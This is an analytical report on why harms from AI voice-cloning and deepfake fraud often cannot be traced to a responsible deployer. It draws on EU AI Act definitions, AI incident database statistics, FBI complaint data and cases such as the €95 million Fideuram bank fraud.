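# Why many AI harms cannot be traced to a responsible deployer

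## What a deployer is and what tracing one requires

A deployer is the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use, such as a hospital that reads scans with an AI program or a lender that uses one to score loan applicants. AI laws and liability rules mostly depend on a court or regulator being able to identify the deployer. Often nobody can do so in cases of fraud with faked voices and faces, or other misuse of freely available models. Tracing a deployer means working back from a harm to the tool behind it, then to the account or copy that produced the output, and then to the person who used it.

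In a hypothetical case, a woman in Lyon answers the phone and hears what sounds like her son, who is studying abroad. The caller is crying and says he has run someone over and a lawyer wants €8,000 before the evening. She sends the money, but the caller is not her son, who has been in a lecture the whole time.

A laboratory had trained a speech model and put it online for anyone to download. A company had used the model to build a voice-cloning website and sold subscriptions. The caller bought one and uploaded twenty seconds of the son's voice from a holiday video. A phone company carried the call, and a bank sent the money the mother lost. The police could look up everyone except the caller in an afternoon.

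### Cloned voices, hosted models and open weights

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to synthesize speech in that person's voice. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI so that it falsely appears to show a real person or event. The definition in the EU's AI Act includes audio, so the call to Lyon contained a deepfake even though the mother only heard a voice.

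How easily an investigator can trace a deployer depends largely on where the model was running. A hosted model runs on its operator's servers, and people reach it through an account or a programming interface. The operator can keep logs, refuse requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers produced by training, and run the model on their own hardware. After the download, the developer may receive no further information about that copy.

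The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count direct downloads as supply under EU law, along with cloud services and programming interfaces. Lawmakers do recognise that providers keep less control over downloaded systems than over hosted ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Its recitals suggest that providers who keep effective control, for instance through a web interface, could follow up and report misuse. On correcting misuse after release, they also take into account how the provider distributed the system, including as open source.

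The Lyon case combines the two arrangements. The laboratory's model is open-weight, but the caller used a copy hosted by a website, so the website has a record of the caller's account and the laboratory has no record of the caller. If the caller had downloaded the model and run it on a laptop, no such account would exist.

### Two definitions of a deployer

The AI Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service "under its own name or trademark", whether or not they charge for it. "Developer" is the everyday word for the same role. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional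 activity. The 2026 amendments did not change either definition, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms.

The company behind the cloning website is plainly a provider. The laboratory may not be, because a model that only produces speech may be neither a finished system nor a general-purpose model. If it is neither, the definition does not cover the people who trained it.

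The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain "authority" as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. This requires no formal standing, and it requires no technical control as long as the deployer decides what the system is for and how to use it. Platforms, hosts and broadcasters that merely pass on other people's AI content are not deployers.

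Researchers who study AI harms often use a different definition. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms involving AI, which its editors compile mostly from news coverage. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a deployer as whoever "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system in the real world. The guide lists attackers as typical examples, along with employers and schools, and makes no exception for private use.

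| Party in the Lyon case | Under the EU AI Act | In the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that trained the model | Provider, if the model is a system or general-purpose | Developer |
| Company selling the cloning website | Provider | Developer, and perhaps deployer, since it runs the system |
| Caller | Deployer, on the Commission's reading | Deployer, under a label such as "scammers" |
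| Phone company | Neither | At most part of the implicated systems |
| Bank | Neither | No role, unless it bears a loss |
| Mother | Neither | Harmed party |

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to avoid entering "unknown" and to record a role when they have no name. An entry's deployer field can therefore be filled in without identifying anyone, so researchers counting unidentified deployers have to decide how to treat such entries. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) coded entries such as "unknown-hacker" as unknown. They used an older version of the definition, under which a deployer was whoever was responsible for the system in the real world.

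The choice of definition can change who counts as the deployer in a single event. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) sets the database's labels aside and codes incidents by Article 3 of the AI Act. It gives the example of an attack on one of Meta's AI systems, for which the database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. The study also found deployers harder to identify than providers. Two language models independently coded a sample of the incidents, and the team measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Across three runs, agreement was between 0.86 and 0.92 on the provider and between 0.66 and 0.84 on the deployer.

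In this report, a user is anyone who operates a tool, for any purpose, and many users are not deployers under EU law. The perpetrator is the person who used AI to cause the harm, regardless of their legal classification.

### Whether a criminal counts as a deployer

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes private use, and Article 2(10) also lifts deployers' duties from individuals engaged in "a purely personal non-professional activity". In its 2026 guidelines, the European Commission treats an activity as professional if it regularly brings a person economic benefit or belongs to a trade, business or freelance occupation. The exception covers only people acting in a capacity that is both personal and non-professional.

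The exemption is still broad. The Commission's examples of exempt use include deepfakes of one's own household and deepfakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity. The draft guidelines were stricter. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the draft denied the exemption to someone who shares a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The final section on personal use has no such example.

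A person who runs voice-cloning fraud as a business fails the ordinary test for personal use, because the income is regular. A single fraudulent call is harder to describe as regular, but the European Commission wrote in its 2025 guidelines that criminal activities cannot count as purely personal, even where the offender neither seeks nor makes any money. The 2026 guidelines do not repeat this, but they refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for the Act's general exclusions. Other unlawful conduct, such as a breach of data protection or consumer law, stays inside the exception. So whether the maker of a cruel fake video is a deployer can depend on whether the video is a crime or only a civil wrong.

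A fraudster never "assumes responsibility" for anything and works by avoiding it, but the Commission interprets authority as depending on who takes the decisions, and the caller took all of them. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it. The Commission requires only that the deployer foresaw this use, as someone who dials a number in Lyon does.

It is less clear who the deployer is in a gang. In the Commission's view, employees who act under a company's control are not separate deployers, because the company is the deployer. But the Commission framed that rule for legal persons, and a fraud ring is not normally one. It seems to be an open question whether the deployer is the caller, the boss who gave the orders or the ring itself as some "other body".

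All of this is the Commission's interpretation. Both sets of guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. But the interpretation is a natural one, and under it the Lyon caller is a deployer, with a deployer's duties, such as labelling deepfakes. This does little for the mother, because the person who robbed her has not been identified.

### The four steps of tracing

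Getting from the phone call to a defendant who can compensate her takes four steps:

1. From the output to the tool that made it.
2. From the tool to the particular account or copy.
3. From the account or copy to a person.
4. From that person to someone a court can reach and who can pay.

Any one of them can fail while the other three would have held.

If the mother did not record the call, nobody can examine the voice, and it may be unclear whether AI was involved at all, since a good mimic on a bad line could fool a frightened parent. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to record voice cloning only when a source explicitly establishes it, and never to guess a developer from a system's style or popularity. The police might still find the caller through the bank account that received the money. Not knowing which tool he used would hardly matter to a prosecution of the caller or a claim against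 him, but it would defeat a claim against the company that sold the tool.

Suppose she did record it, and an expert can show which model made the voice. If the caller ran a downloaded copy, investigators cannot trace the caller any further through the model, because thousands of people may have the same file and the developer has no list of them. Investigators have more to work with if the caller used a hosted tool. The European Commission notes that a provider may learn of misuse when the system runs on a platform it controls and it carries out checks.

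Investigators who have identified an account must still identify the person who used it. The cloning website might hand over everything it has on the subscriber, which might be only a throwaway email address, a network address in a third country and the number of a stolen payment card. Investigators would then know the tool, the account and the minute of the upload, but not who made the call.

Discussions of AI tend to leave out the last step. The police may learn the caller's name and find that he lives in a country that will neither extradite him nor enforce a French judgment. Or they may arrest him in Marseille after he has spent the money. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay damages judgment-proof, and the prospect of owing damages does little to deter him. A criminal court can still send him to prison, but that would not get the mother her €8,000 back.

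The steps do not have to come in this order, and the first two are sometimes unnecessary because phone and payment records can lead to a person without evidence from the AI tool. These records are held by intermediaries, which are the banks, phone companies, platforms and tool sellers between perpetrator and victim.

Knowing the developer does little to identify the deployer. The developer of a well-known open-weight model is easy to find once the model has been identified, because the name is on the download page. But the name doesn't help establish which copy made the voice, who was running that copy, or whether that person has any money. The developer may well be solvent and within a court's reach, which makes it an attractive defendant, but a claim against it must concern its own conduct and have a separate legal basis.

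### A missing person is a different problem from divided blame

Much writing on responsibility for AI deals with a different problem, which is how to share the blame when everyone involved is known. Richards and colleagues discuss the fatal crash of a Tesla Model S in 2016, when the car, in its Autopilot mode, failed to detect a truck crossing its path. The manufacturer and the driver were both known. The dispute in such a case is about what each should have done, and to resolve it courts can order disclosure of documents, hear experts, shift the burden of proof and divide the damages. These measures depend on knowing who the parties are, since a judge who assigns 60% of the fault to an unknown caller cannot collect that share of the damages from him.

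Identifying a deployer does not guarantee accountability or redress. Richards and colleagues looked at which incidents in the database had drawn a formal public response, and found that having a known developer and deployer was not associated with more accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and deployer drew few formal responses or none. The strongest demands for new laws followed incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes. The evidence is thin, since only 48 incidents had a response on record and the database depends on what the press chooses to cover.

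The two problems also occur together. In most of the fraud incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to US-listed companies, a third party or a user had misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. A victim can easily identify Meta but often can't find the advertiser, so a victim who sues Meta may have to argue about shared blame while the advertiser is absent from the case.

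## How often no responsible party is identified

Most of the evidence on how often the party behind an AI harm goes unidentified comes from archives of news stories. Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. They checked whether each incident's developer and deployer fields identified anyone, and did not count placeholder names.

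The published figures are the share of incidents with both parties known (71.5%), the share where one organisation or person filled both roles, and the share with neither party known. The other two rows below are calculated by subtraction, and the incident numbers are approximate.

| Developer and deployer | Share of incidents | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Both known, and the same | Almost 45% | 430 |
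| Both known, and different | About 27% | 255 |
| Only one known | About 19% | 185 |
| Neither known | 9.4% | 90 |

About 80% of the incidents with neither party known involved deepfakes, most of them shared anonymously on social media. The group also includes 44 attempted or successful scams, including a call to two Canadians in their son's cloned voice. Richards and colleagues think the platforms are partly why nobody can be found. A user can post under an unverified pseudonym without saying where the file came from, so a reporter who sees the video can't name who made it or what tool they used.

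### Incidents where only the deployer is missing

The 9.4% leaves out many cases in which the perpetrator is unknown. If a journalist identified the website that cloned the son's voice in the Lyon case, the incident would move up a row in the table because the developer would be known, but the caller would be no easier to find.

The share of incidents with an unknown deployer must therefore lie between 9.4% and 28.5%, the sum of the last two rows. It would reach 28.5% only if the deployer were the unknown party in every incident where only one party is known. That is unlikely, because sometimes the deployer is obvious and the developer is not, as when an employer screens applicants with software from a vendor the press never names. Richards and colleagues could not identify the developer in 32% of incidents that harmed people who had to deal with an AI system as part of something else, such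 as applying for a job.

The AI Incident Database's labels also add some uncertainty. Its *Unknown actor* page lists "Social media accounts" among the deployers of a fake image of the Canadian prime minister, and "Deepfake technology developers" among its developers. A researcher who searched only for the word "unknown" would count that developer as known.

A name in the deployer field can also mislead. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown fraudsters* page links to an Australian case in which scammers allegedly used AI-generated corporate materials. The listed deployers include two named companies alongside unknown cybercriminals, and in such a fraud a company name may be part of the deception. Conversely, "unknown" can mean that the database's editors had no name to enter, even when the police had several suspects. A $35 million fraud against a Japanese company's Hong Kong branch has four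 overlapping labels for unknown deployers, although Emirati investigators alleged that at least 17 people took part.

### Responses when nobody is known

Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that record a response to an incident. They wanted official statements from developers and deployers, but according to Richards and colleagues, only five of the 163 tagged reports were of this kind. Most of the rest recorded what victims, parents or legislators had said and done, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist.

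The 163 reports belong to 48 incidents. In about 14 of these (29%), neither the developer nor the deployer was known, three times the share of such incidents in the whole database. Roughly 15% of the incidents with neither party known had a tagged response, compared with about 4% of those where one organisation was both developer and deployer.

The finding that identifiable parties did not bring more accountability depends heavily on what counts as a response. In Westfield, New Jersey, students circulated AI-generated nude images of girls at their high school. Parents organised, the police investigated, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on such images. The incident has 21 tagged responses, but the record shows no perpetrator being held accountable. The police recovered no images, which made it hard to trace their origin or identify who had made them.

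When the company was known, it was not always held to account. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents that drew a response and in which an organisation that was both developer and deployer had harmed its users. In three, authorities held the organisation to account, partly under existing trading and data law. The other responses were mostly slight. Microsoft, for example, published a blog post after its chatbot Tay tweeted racist messages, but it opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation.

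The researchers suggest that the lack of any recourse drove the public demands in cases like Westfield. That seems plausible, but with 14 incidents, a few famous ones can account for most of the pattern. The finding also does not show that victims do better without a defendant.

### More recent counts

Deliberate misuse accounts for a growing share of incidents in the database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify these incidents by type of risk and by cause. It attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those reported in 2025, to malicious actors. Of 426 incidents in the malicious category, 329 (77%) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The tracker classed 51% of all incidents as intentional. A later update from the repository still puts that share at about half, and lists deepfake video generation as the most common primary purpose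 of the systems involved.

We can't infer from intent whether the responsible party was identified, since a fraudster may have been named and imprisoned. The classifier also makes mistakes, although its developers report that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But if incidents with unknown parties are mostly deepfakes and scams, and these make up a growing share of incidents each year, then an average over the whole database probably understates how often the responsible party has been unknown in recent years.

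Allmendinger and colleagues made a newer and larger count by combining the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, 1,706 (45%) have no recorded AI actor, the study's term for an organisation that provided or deployed the system.

These 1,706 incidents alone are 19% of the full collection, about twice the share that Richards and colleagues found for incidents with neither party known. The difference is not good evidence of a rise over time. Around two-thirds of the newer collection comes from the OECD monitor, which groups news reports into events and was not part of the earlier study. Allmendinger and colleagues also coded incidents differently, applying a language model to the articles instead of using the database's fields,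 and treating a bare category such as "scammers" as unknown.

Some cases in the newer data with no recorded deployer may involve people whose names the police know. The codebook follows the AI Act's exception for personal use, so someone who makes a revenge deepfake on their own does not count as a deployer, although someone who runs a scam for money does.

In the same study, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents (75%) involved no provider or deployer registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The researchers looked for registered companies because they were comparing incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, so this figure does not measure how often the responsible party is unknown. An organisation can be well known without being registered. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet,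 and TikTok, Anthropic and X came next among the private companies. Public bodies can also be deployers without being registered. The 1,706 malicious incidents with no named actor make up only a quarter of the 6,771.

The same filter shows how research on corporate responsibility can miss anonymous harms when it starts with companies. Malicious use made up 43% of all the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, but only 8% of the 1,901 they could match to company filings.

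### The FBI's AI-related complaints

Police statistics don't depend on newspapers, but they measure something different. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports of online crime directly from the public, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives separate figures for AI-related complaints. The shares here are calculated from the report's totals.

| 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | AI-related share |
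|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Losses to business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Losses to romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. Confidence fraud includes calls like the one to Lyon. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to such "distress" scams, less than 1% of the AI-related total.

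AI-related complaints involved average losses of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. The difference is largely due to investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI and makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. Excluding investment fraud, the average is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for complaints overall.

In these statistics, a complaint is "AI related" if it refers to AI, even if nobody has established that the offender used any. The label is also new, at least in the tables for victims aged 60 and over, where the FBI has no figures for 2023 or 2024, so those tables cannot show a trend. The report does not include the number of complaints, out of 22,364, that led to an identified suspect, so its figures can help us estimate the size of the problem but not how often tracing fails.

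### Victims who miss AI and victims who imagine it

Many victims of investment fraud may well not realise how far AI may be involved, since they cannot see whether a chatbot or a person wrote the messages. The FBI takes this to be demonstrated by the fact that total investment losses far exceed those linked to AI. The gap doesn't demonstrate it, because the 93% of losses not linked to AI would look the same if the fraudsters had used no AI.

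Data on age weakly support the FBI's view. People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of those that mention AI. Older victims may be less likely to suspect AI, but fraudsters may also use it less often on them or use it in different kinds of fraud.

Victims can also report AI when none was used. A parent fooled by a human mimic may tell the police that the voice was a clone because they have read about such scams. A victim of a fake "AI trading" scheme may mention AI because the fraudster advertised it, even if no software was involved. Both complaints would get the AI label. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, calls the $893 million a floor, but that is true only if such false alarms are rare. The incident database has the same problem, which is why its editors write "reportedly" and "purported" in many of their summaries.

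Many victims never report. The headline of Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and estimates of the total at up to $500 billion or more a year. The two figures may cover different countries or crimes, so dividing one by the other does not give a reporting rate. Still, they suggest that losses from AI fraud could be well above the FBI's figure, even if some of its AI-related complaints are mistaken.

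### Press coverage and late arrests

Newspapers prefer surprising and controversial events. The AI Incident Database takes its reports almost entirely from English-language media, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds each. Large technology companies appear as developer or deployer in 35% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues analysed. Such coverage adds incidents in which everyone involved is known, while a family that loses €8,000 to a stranger on the phone may never make the news. An arrest can also prompt newspapers to report a fraud, which would make solved cases more visible than unsolved ones.

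Celebrity deepfakes, by contrast, inflate the share of recorded cases with no identified perpetrator, because they attract reporters and their makers are often anonymous. The databases probably still understate how often ordinary fraud has no identified perpetrator, because they miss so many small cases, but nobody has compared the size of the two effects.

The share of incidents with an unknown perpetrator tends to be too high because an incident may be recorded before anyone identifies the perpetrator. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues had both the date the harm began and the database's date, the database's date was a median of 117 days later, and in a quarter of cases it was at most five days later. Fraud investigations can take far longer. If the police make an arrest a year later and nobody adds an article about it, the database still lists the perpetrator as unknown.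 The language model that coded the newer collection could not correct this, because it was instructed to use only the records and articles on file.

### What the figures can support

Most recorded AI incidents have at least one identifiable party. In the 2025 data about nine in ten did, though sometimes that party was only the developer. Incidents with no identified party are concentrated in deliberate misuse, where close to half of those in the newer collection have no named organisation behind the system. Both results are fairly secure as descriptions of what the press reports, and the biases would have to be very large to reverse the contrast between them.

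These figures do not give a voice-cloning victim's chance of finding out who called. The 45% could understate how often victims never find out, if small unsolved frauds rarely reach a newspaper, or overstate it, if many of the unnamed perpetrators were caught later. The data also do not show that AI makes fraudsters harder to find, because telephone fraud was often anonymous before voice cloning and the incident databases contain no ordinary frauds for comparison. The FBI has complaints about both AI and ordinary fraud but does not publish the outcomes for each. A police force could learn much more by taking a sample of complaints with confirmed AI use and a matched sample without it, and comparing how many in each had led to a named suspect after two years.

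## How deepfake and voice-cloning fraud hides its author

A fraud with a cloned voice or face usually has five stages. The fraudsters find a recording of the person they want to imitate, feed it to a cloning tool, contact the victim, receive the payment and launder the money. Each stage leaves records, but different organisations hold them, often in different countries, and some lead only to a false name. A fraud against the Italian bank Fideuram in February 2026 is a useful example because the public record includes details from a court order as well as press reports.

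### The Fideuram fraud

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. On 23 February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. The impostor wanted Fideuram to make payments for the urgent, secret purchase of a foreign bank. Molesini did not recognise the number, but the familiar tone persuaded him, according to *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), an online article that retells a Milan court's seizure decree.

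Then Molesini got a phone call from someone posing as Paolo Nastasi, the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised his voice, but the fraudsters had cloned it with AI without Nastasi's knowledge, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which cites the original story in the newspaper Corriere della Sera. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied company names and account details. Williams adds that the false lawyer sent a power of attorney, apparently signed by Intesa's management, and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead.

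The fraudsters also prepared Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, who would have to make the payments. He received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the company's chief executive, telling him to expect confidential instructions from the chairman. When Molesini gave those instructions, they seemed to confirm the message.

Fideuram sent €95.18 million abroad in three days. According to the figures Williams takes from the decree, about €52.6 million went to companies in Portugal on 23 and 24 February, and €42.6 million went to an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong on 25 February. That day, a Portuguese bank, Banco BPI, warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Fideuram recovered all the money sent to Hong Kong. Of the money sent to Portugal, Banco BPI still held €13.1 million, which the authorities froze, but about €39.5 million was gone.

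If these figures are right, all the missing money passed through Portugal, where the fraudsters had a day or two to move it before anyone raised the alarm. According to most press accounts, the money went mainly to China and Hong Kong, which doesn't fit the decree's figures well.

The totals also vary. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports €59 million recovered and €36 million missing, with the missing money already converted to bitcoin. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) gives the same missing sum but only about €53 million recovered, which leaves some €6 million unaccounted for. Williams's figures add up, and La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* also reports €39.5 million missing. However, Williams's article is a loose retelling on a minor website, so it seems safest to say that between €36 million and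 €40 million is missing.

Prosecutors in Milan have one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli citizen, and are looking for the rest of the group. One of Reuters' sources said the suspect lives outside Europe and that the suspected offence is computer fraud. Prosecutors are not investigating Molesini, who resigned in March for what he called personal reasons.

### Records at each stage

| Stage | Record | Who holds it | How the link to a person breaks |
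|---|---|---|---|
| Source recording | Visits to a public video or web page | Platform or website | Many innocent people saw the same recording |
| Cloning tool | Account, uploaded sample, generated audio | Operator of a hosted tool, or only the perpetrator if the model runs on a private computer | The account has a false name, or there is no account |
| Contact | Phone numbers, messages, email data | Phone company, messaging service, email provider, victim | The number or address belongs to someone else |
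| Payment | Sender, recipient, amount and time | Banks and payment firms | The recipient is a shell company or a hired account holder |
| Laundering | Cryptocurrency transfers and customer files | Public ledger and exchanges | The exchange does not know its customer or will not give the name |

### The recording and the cloning tool

Fraudsters can easily find recordings of a prominent person's voice. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) lists interviews, conferences and company videos as typical sources. The website that hosts a video may log its visitors, but a partner at a large law firm has probably appeared in many videos, and investigators would not know which one the fraudsters used. Even if they did, nearly all the viewers in the log would be innocent.

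The son's voice in the Lyon case came from a holiday video that perhaps only a few hundred people could see, so it might be worth checking who they were. In the Fideuram case, the choice of voice may be a better lead than the recording. The fraudsters knew that Molesini was acquainted with Nastasi, and they knew who ran the bank's treasury and how to reach him on WhatsApp. Investigators could ask who had access to all of this, although much of it may have been public or for sale.

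Nobody appears to have publicly identified the cloning tool. Reuters, Il Post and il Giornale all report that the fraudsters cloned the lawyer's voice, but none of them names a tool, mentions a recording of the call, or explains how investigators established that the voice was synthetic. Nastasi's denial that he made the call would not rule out a human mimic. Prosecutors may well have better evidence that they have not released, but the public evidence of AI use is much weaker than the evidence of the transfers.

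As in the Lyon case, no one can bring a claim against the tool's seller without knowing which tool was used, but a prosecution may still be possible. The Milan prosecutors found their suspect by tracing the money.

The best-known earlier case of this kind is the 2024 fraud against the British engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. Il Post's brief account does not name Arup and mistakenly calls it a financial institution. An employee received a message about a confidential transaction and became suspicious. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference, where a deepfake of the firm's finance chief confirmed the request. The company lost $25 million.

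In both cases the fraudsters first sent an ordinary text message, which gave the victim some reason for doubt. The deepfake that followed seemed to remove that doubt. An investigator who examined only the synthetic voice or video would miss the earlier messages, which may be easier to trace to a person.

A video conference can leave more evidence than a phone call, since the conferencing company may have records of the invitation and the accounts that joined. But the faces and voices are lost unless somebody records the call. Il Post's account of the Arup fraud, written more than two years later, mentions no suspect or recovered money, but it is only a few sentences long, so we can't conclude much from the omission.

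### Messages, calls and emails

A criminal who breaks into a company's computers may leave traces there. According to il Giornale, the Fideuram fraudsters did not need to break into anything. The bank would have the messages on two phones, the emails and the forged documents, but no record of an intrusion that might show where the fraudsters were.

A messaging service can usually connect an account to a phone number, and a phone company can connect the number to a subscriber, but the subscriber may have nothing to do with the fraud. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), an investigation by the American nonprofit C4ADS with the Associated Press, describes a group of software products used in scam compounds and the services that supported them. Some of these services supplied temporary phone numbers for opening accounts, and one was a marketplace where people could rent out the numbers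 of their own SIM cards. An investigator who looks up a rented number might find the SIM card's owner, who may know nothing about the customer who rented it.

Other services in the same group supplied internet addresses from more than 200 countries and territories, or gave each social media account its own address so that platforms would be less likely to link the accounts. Even if a platform complies with a court order and gives police accurate records of every login, those records may not help them locate the user.

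Email has a similar weakness. Fraudsters can make a message appear to come from a law firm, which is known as spoofing. The email's technical data may reveal the server that sent it, and the company that runs the server may have a customer on file. The investigator again has an account and still needs to find out who was using it.

The cloned voice made the deception more convincing, but the caller hid mainly by using older techniques, none of which require AI.

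### Bank transfers

Bank records are usually the best evidence in these cases, because a bank must know where it sent the money. Fideuram knew every recipient company and account within hours. A public register also lists a company's directors and address. But the directors may have lent their names for a fee, or someone else may have used their identities, and they may never have met the organisers.

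Fast payments make the problem worse. Italy's financial intelligence unit (UIF, 2026) warned in June that organised criminals were using instant payments and virtual IBANs for fraud. A virtual IBAN looks like an ordinary account number but redirects money to another account, so the payer may not be able to tell which bank or country it reaches. UIF also noted that many newer financial firms have no direct contact with their customers, which makes it easier to open an account under a false identity.

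In two other Milan cases, the money went abroad. In May 2026, after a voice-cloning fraud, a bank manager allegedly authorised payments of about €24 million. The money moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain before the authorities recovered part of it in Barcelona. A smaller bank lost about €2 million and recovered part of it in Croatia. La Stampa identifies the victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. According to il Giornale, prosecutors have suspects in both cases but have found no connection between the three frauds.

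Investigators need help from another authority at each border. Milan prosecutors worked with colleagues in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, to freeze the money in Portugal. For the rest, they have sent letters rogatory, formal requests from a court in one country to a court in another. These can take months, while the fraudsters needed only a day or two.

Recovering the money does not identify the caller. In 2025 fraudsters imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked the businessman Massimo Moratti to pay a ransom for journalists who did not exist. Moratti sent two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account, as L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto* reports, and the authorities blocked the money there. To recover it, they had to find the account in time, but they did not need to know who had imitated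 the voice.

### Cryptocurrency

Il Post explains that criminals convert money into bitcoin to take it out of the banking system and make it harder to trace. However, bitcoin and similar currencies record every transfer on a public ledger. The ledger shows the addresses that sent and received the coins but not the names of their owners.

ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, used these ledgers to follow money from Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Its reporters traced a year of transfers from Huione's addresses to several thousand customer accounts at Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and from there to the large wallets where Binance pools customers' funds. Once coins are in a shared wallet, the ledger no longer shows whose they are, so an investigator needs the exchange's customer records.

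Crypto exchanges do not always disclose who owns a wallet. ICIJ's *Hunt for missing millions unmasks one crypto exchange hidden inside another* describes how a lawyer named Hupkes traced missing money to a wallet at the exchange Huobi. Hupkes asked Huobi to freeze the wallet and name its owner, but the exchange's unnamed representatives referred the lawyer to the authorities in Seychelles. Months later, a Dutch judge ordered Huobi to comply or pay a fine of up to $2.1 million. By then, Huobi had renamed itself HTX and closed its Seychelles operations without publicly disclosing where its new headquarters were.

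A wallet's owner may also be another exchange. ACAMS's *Court filings, blockchain data tie nested exchange to crypto scams* reproduces an email in which lawyers for one such exchange, Kyrrex, told Hupkes that it pooled its customers' coins across accounts at several other exchanges, including Huobi. Huobi could therefore correctly name Kyrrex as its customer without knowing whose money it was. Kyrrex also directed users to a Telegram bot that a website advertised as having no identity checks.

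According to Williams, the Milan investigators traced at least $4,260, about one ten-thousandth of the missing money, through the ledger to an account in the suspect's name at Stake.com, an online casino. They have not yet established whether the suspect controlled the account or what part he might have played in the fraud.

Williams also found that a man of the same name had received a 43-month sentence in the United States in 2018 for his part in a ring whose members posed as executives and asked employees to pay for secret takeovers. Williams accepts that the resemblance, though striking, doesn't prove anything about the Fideuram case. A criminal opening an account in someone else's name might even choose a person with such a record.

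Even a conviction might not reveal who made the call, because the convicted person may have laundered the money without taking part in the call. Huione Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace that has since gone offline, served online fraudsters across Southeast Asia. Merchants there sold money laundering, stolen personal data and websites, according to Elliptic, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, and the marketplace received more than $31 billion in cryptocurrency. In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized an account used to help run the marketplace. When fraudsters buy each stage of a fraud from a different merchant, an arrested launderer may know the caller only by a username.

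### Haotian AI

Some merchants sell deepfake software in the same way. Haotian AI, a Chinese-language product, changes a person's face during a live video call. *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, a 404 Media report, describes how its reporter obtained a copy after weeks of messages with the sellers. In a test on Microsoft Teams, a man with a gaming laptop took on the reporter's face. The fake face stayed convincing when he pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin.

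The software works with WhatsApp, Zoom and other common platforms. 404 Media found that the sellers demonstrated it by impersonating at least one American police department. 404 Media also connected the software to Chinese money-laundering networks and to businesses that serve the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. The creators have taken in more than $4 million.

404 Media concluded that Haotian AI is probably based on free, open-source face-swapping tools. Its customers are therefore mostly paying for technical support, which lets people with little skill run a live deepfake. Tracing a deepfake to one of those tools would lead only to the tool's programmers, who may not know that Haotian exists.

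Police who seized the seller's messages and payment records might learn much more about the customers than they could from any download page, because someone who needs help with installation has to pay the seller and write to it, perhaps many times. But a business that sells to criminals has good reason to delete its records and little reason to answer a court in another country.

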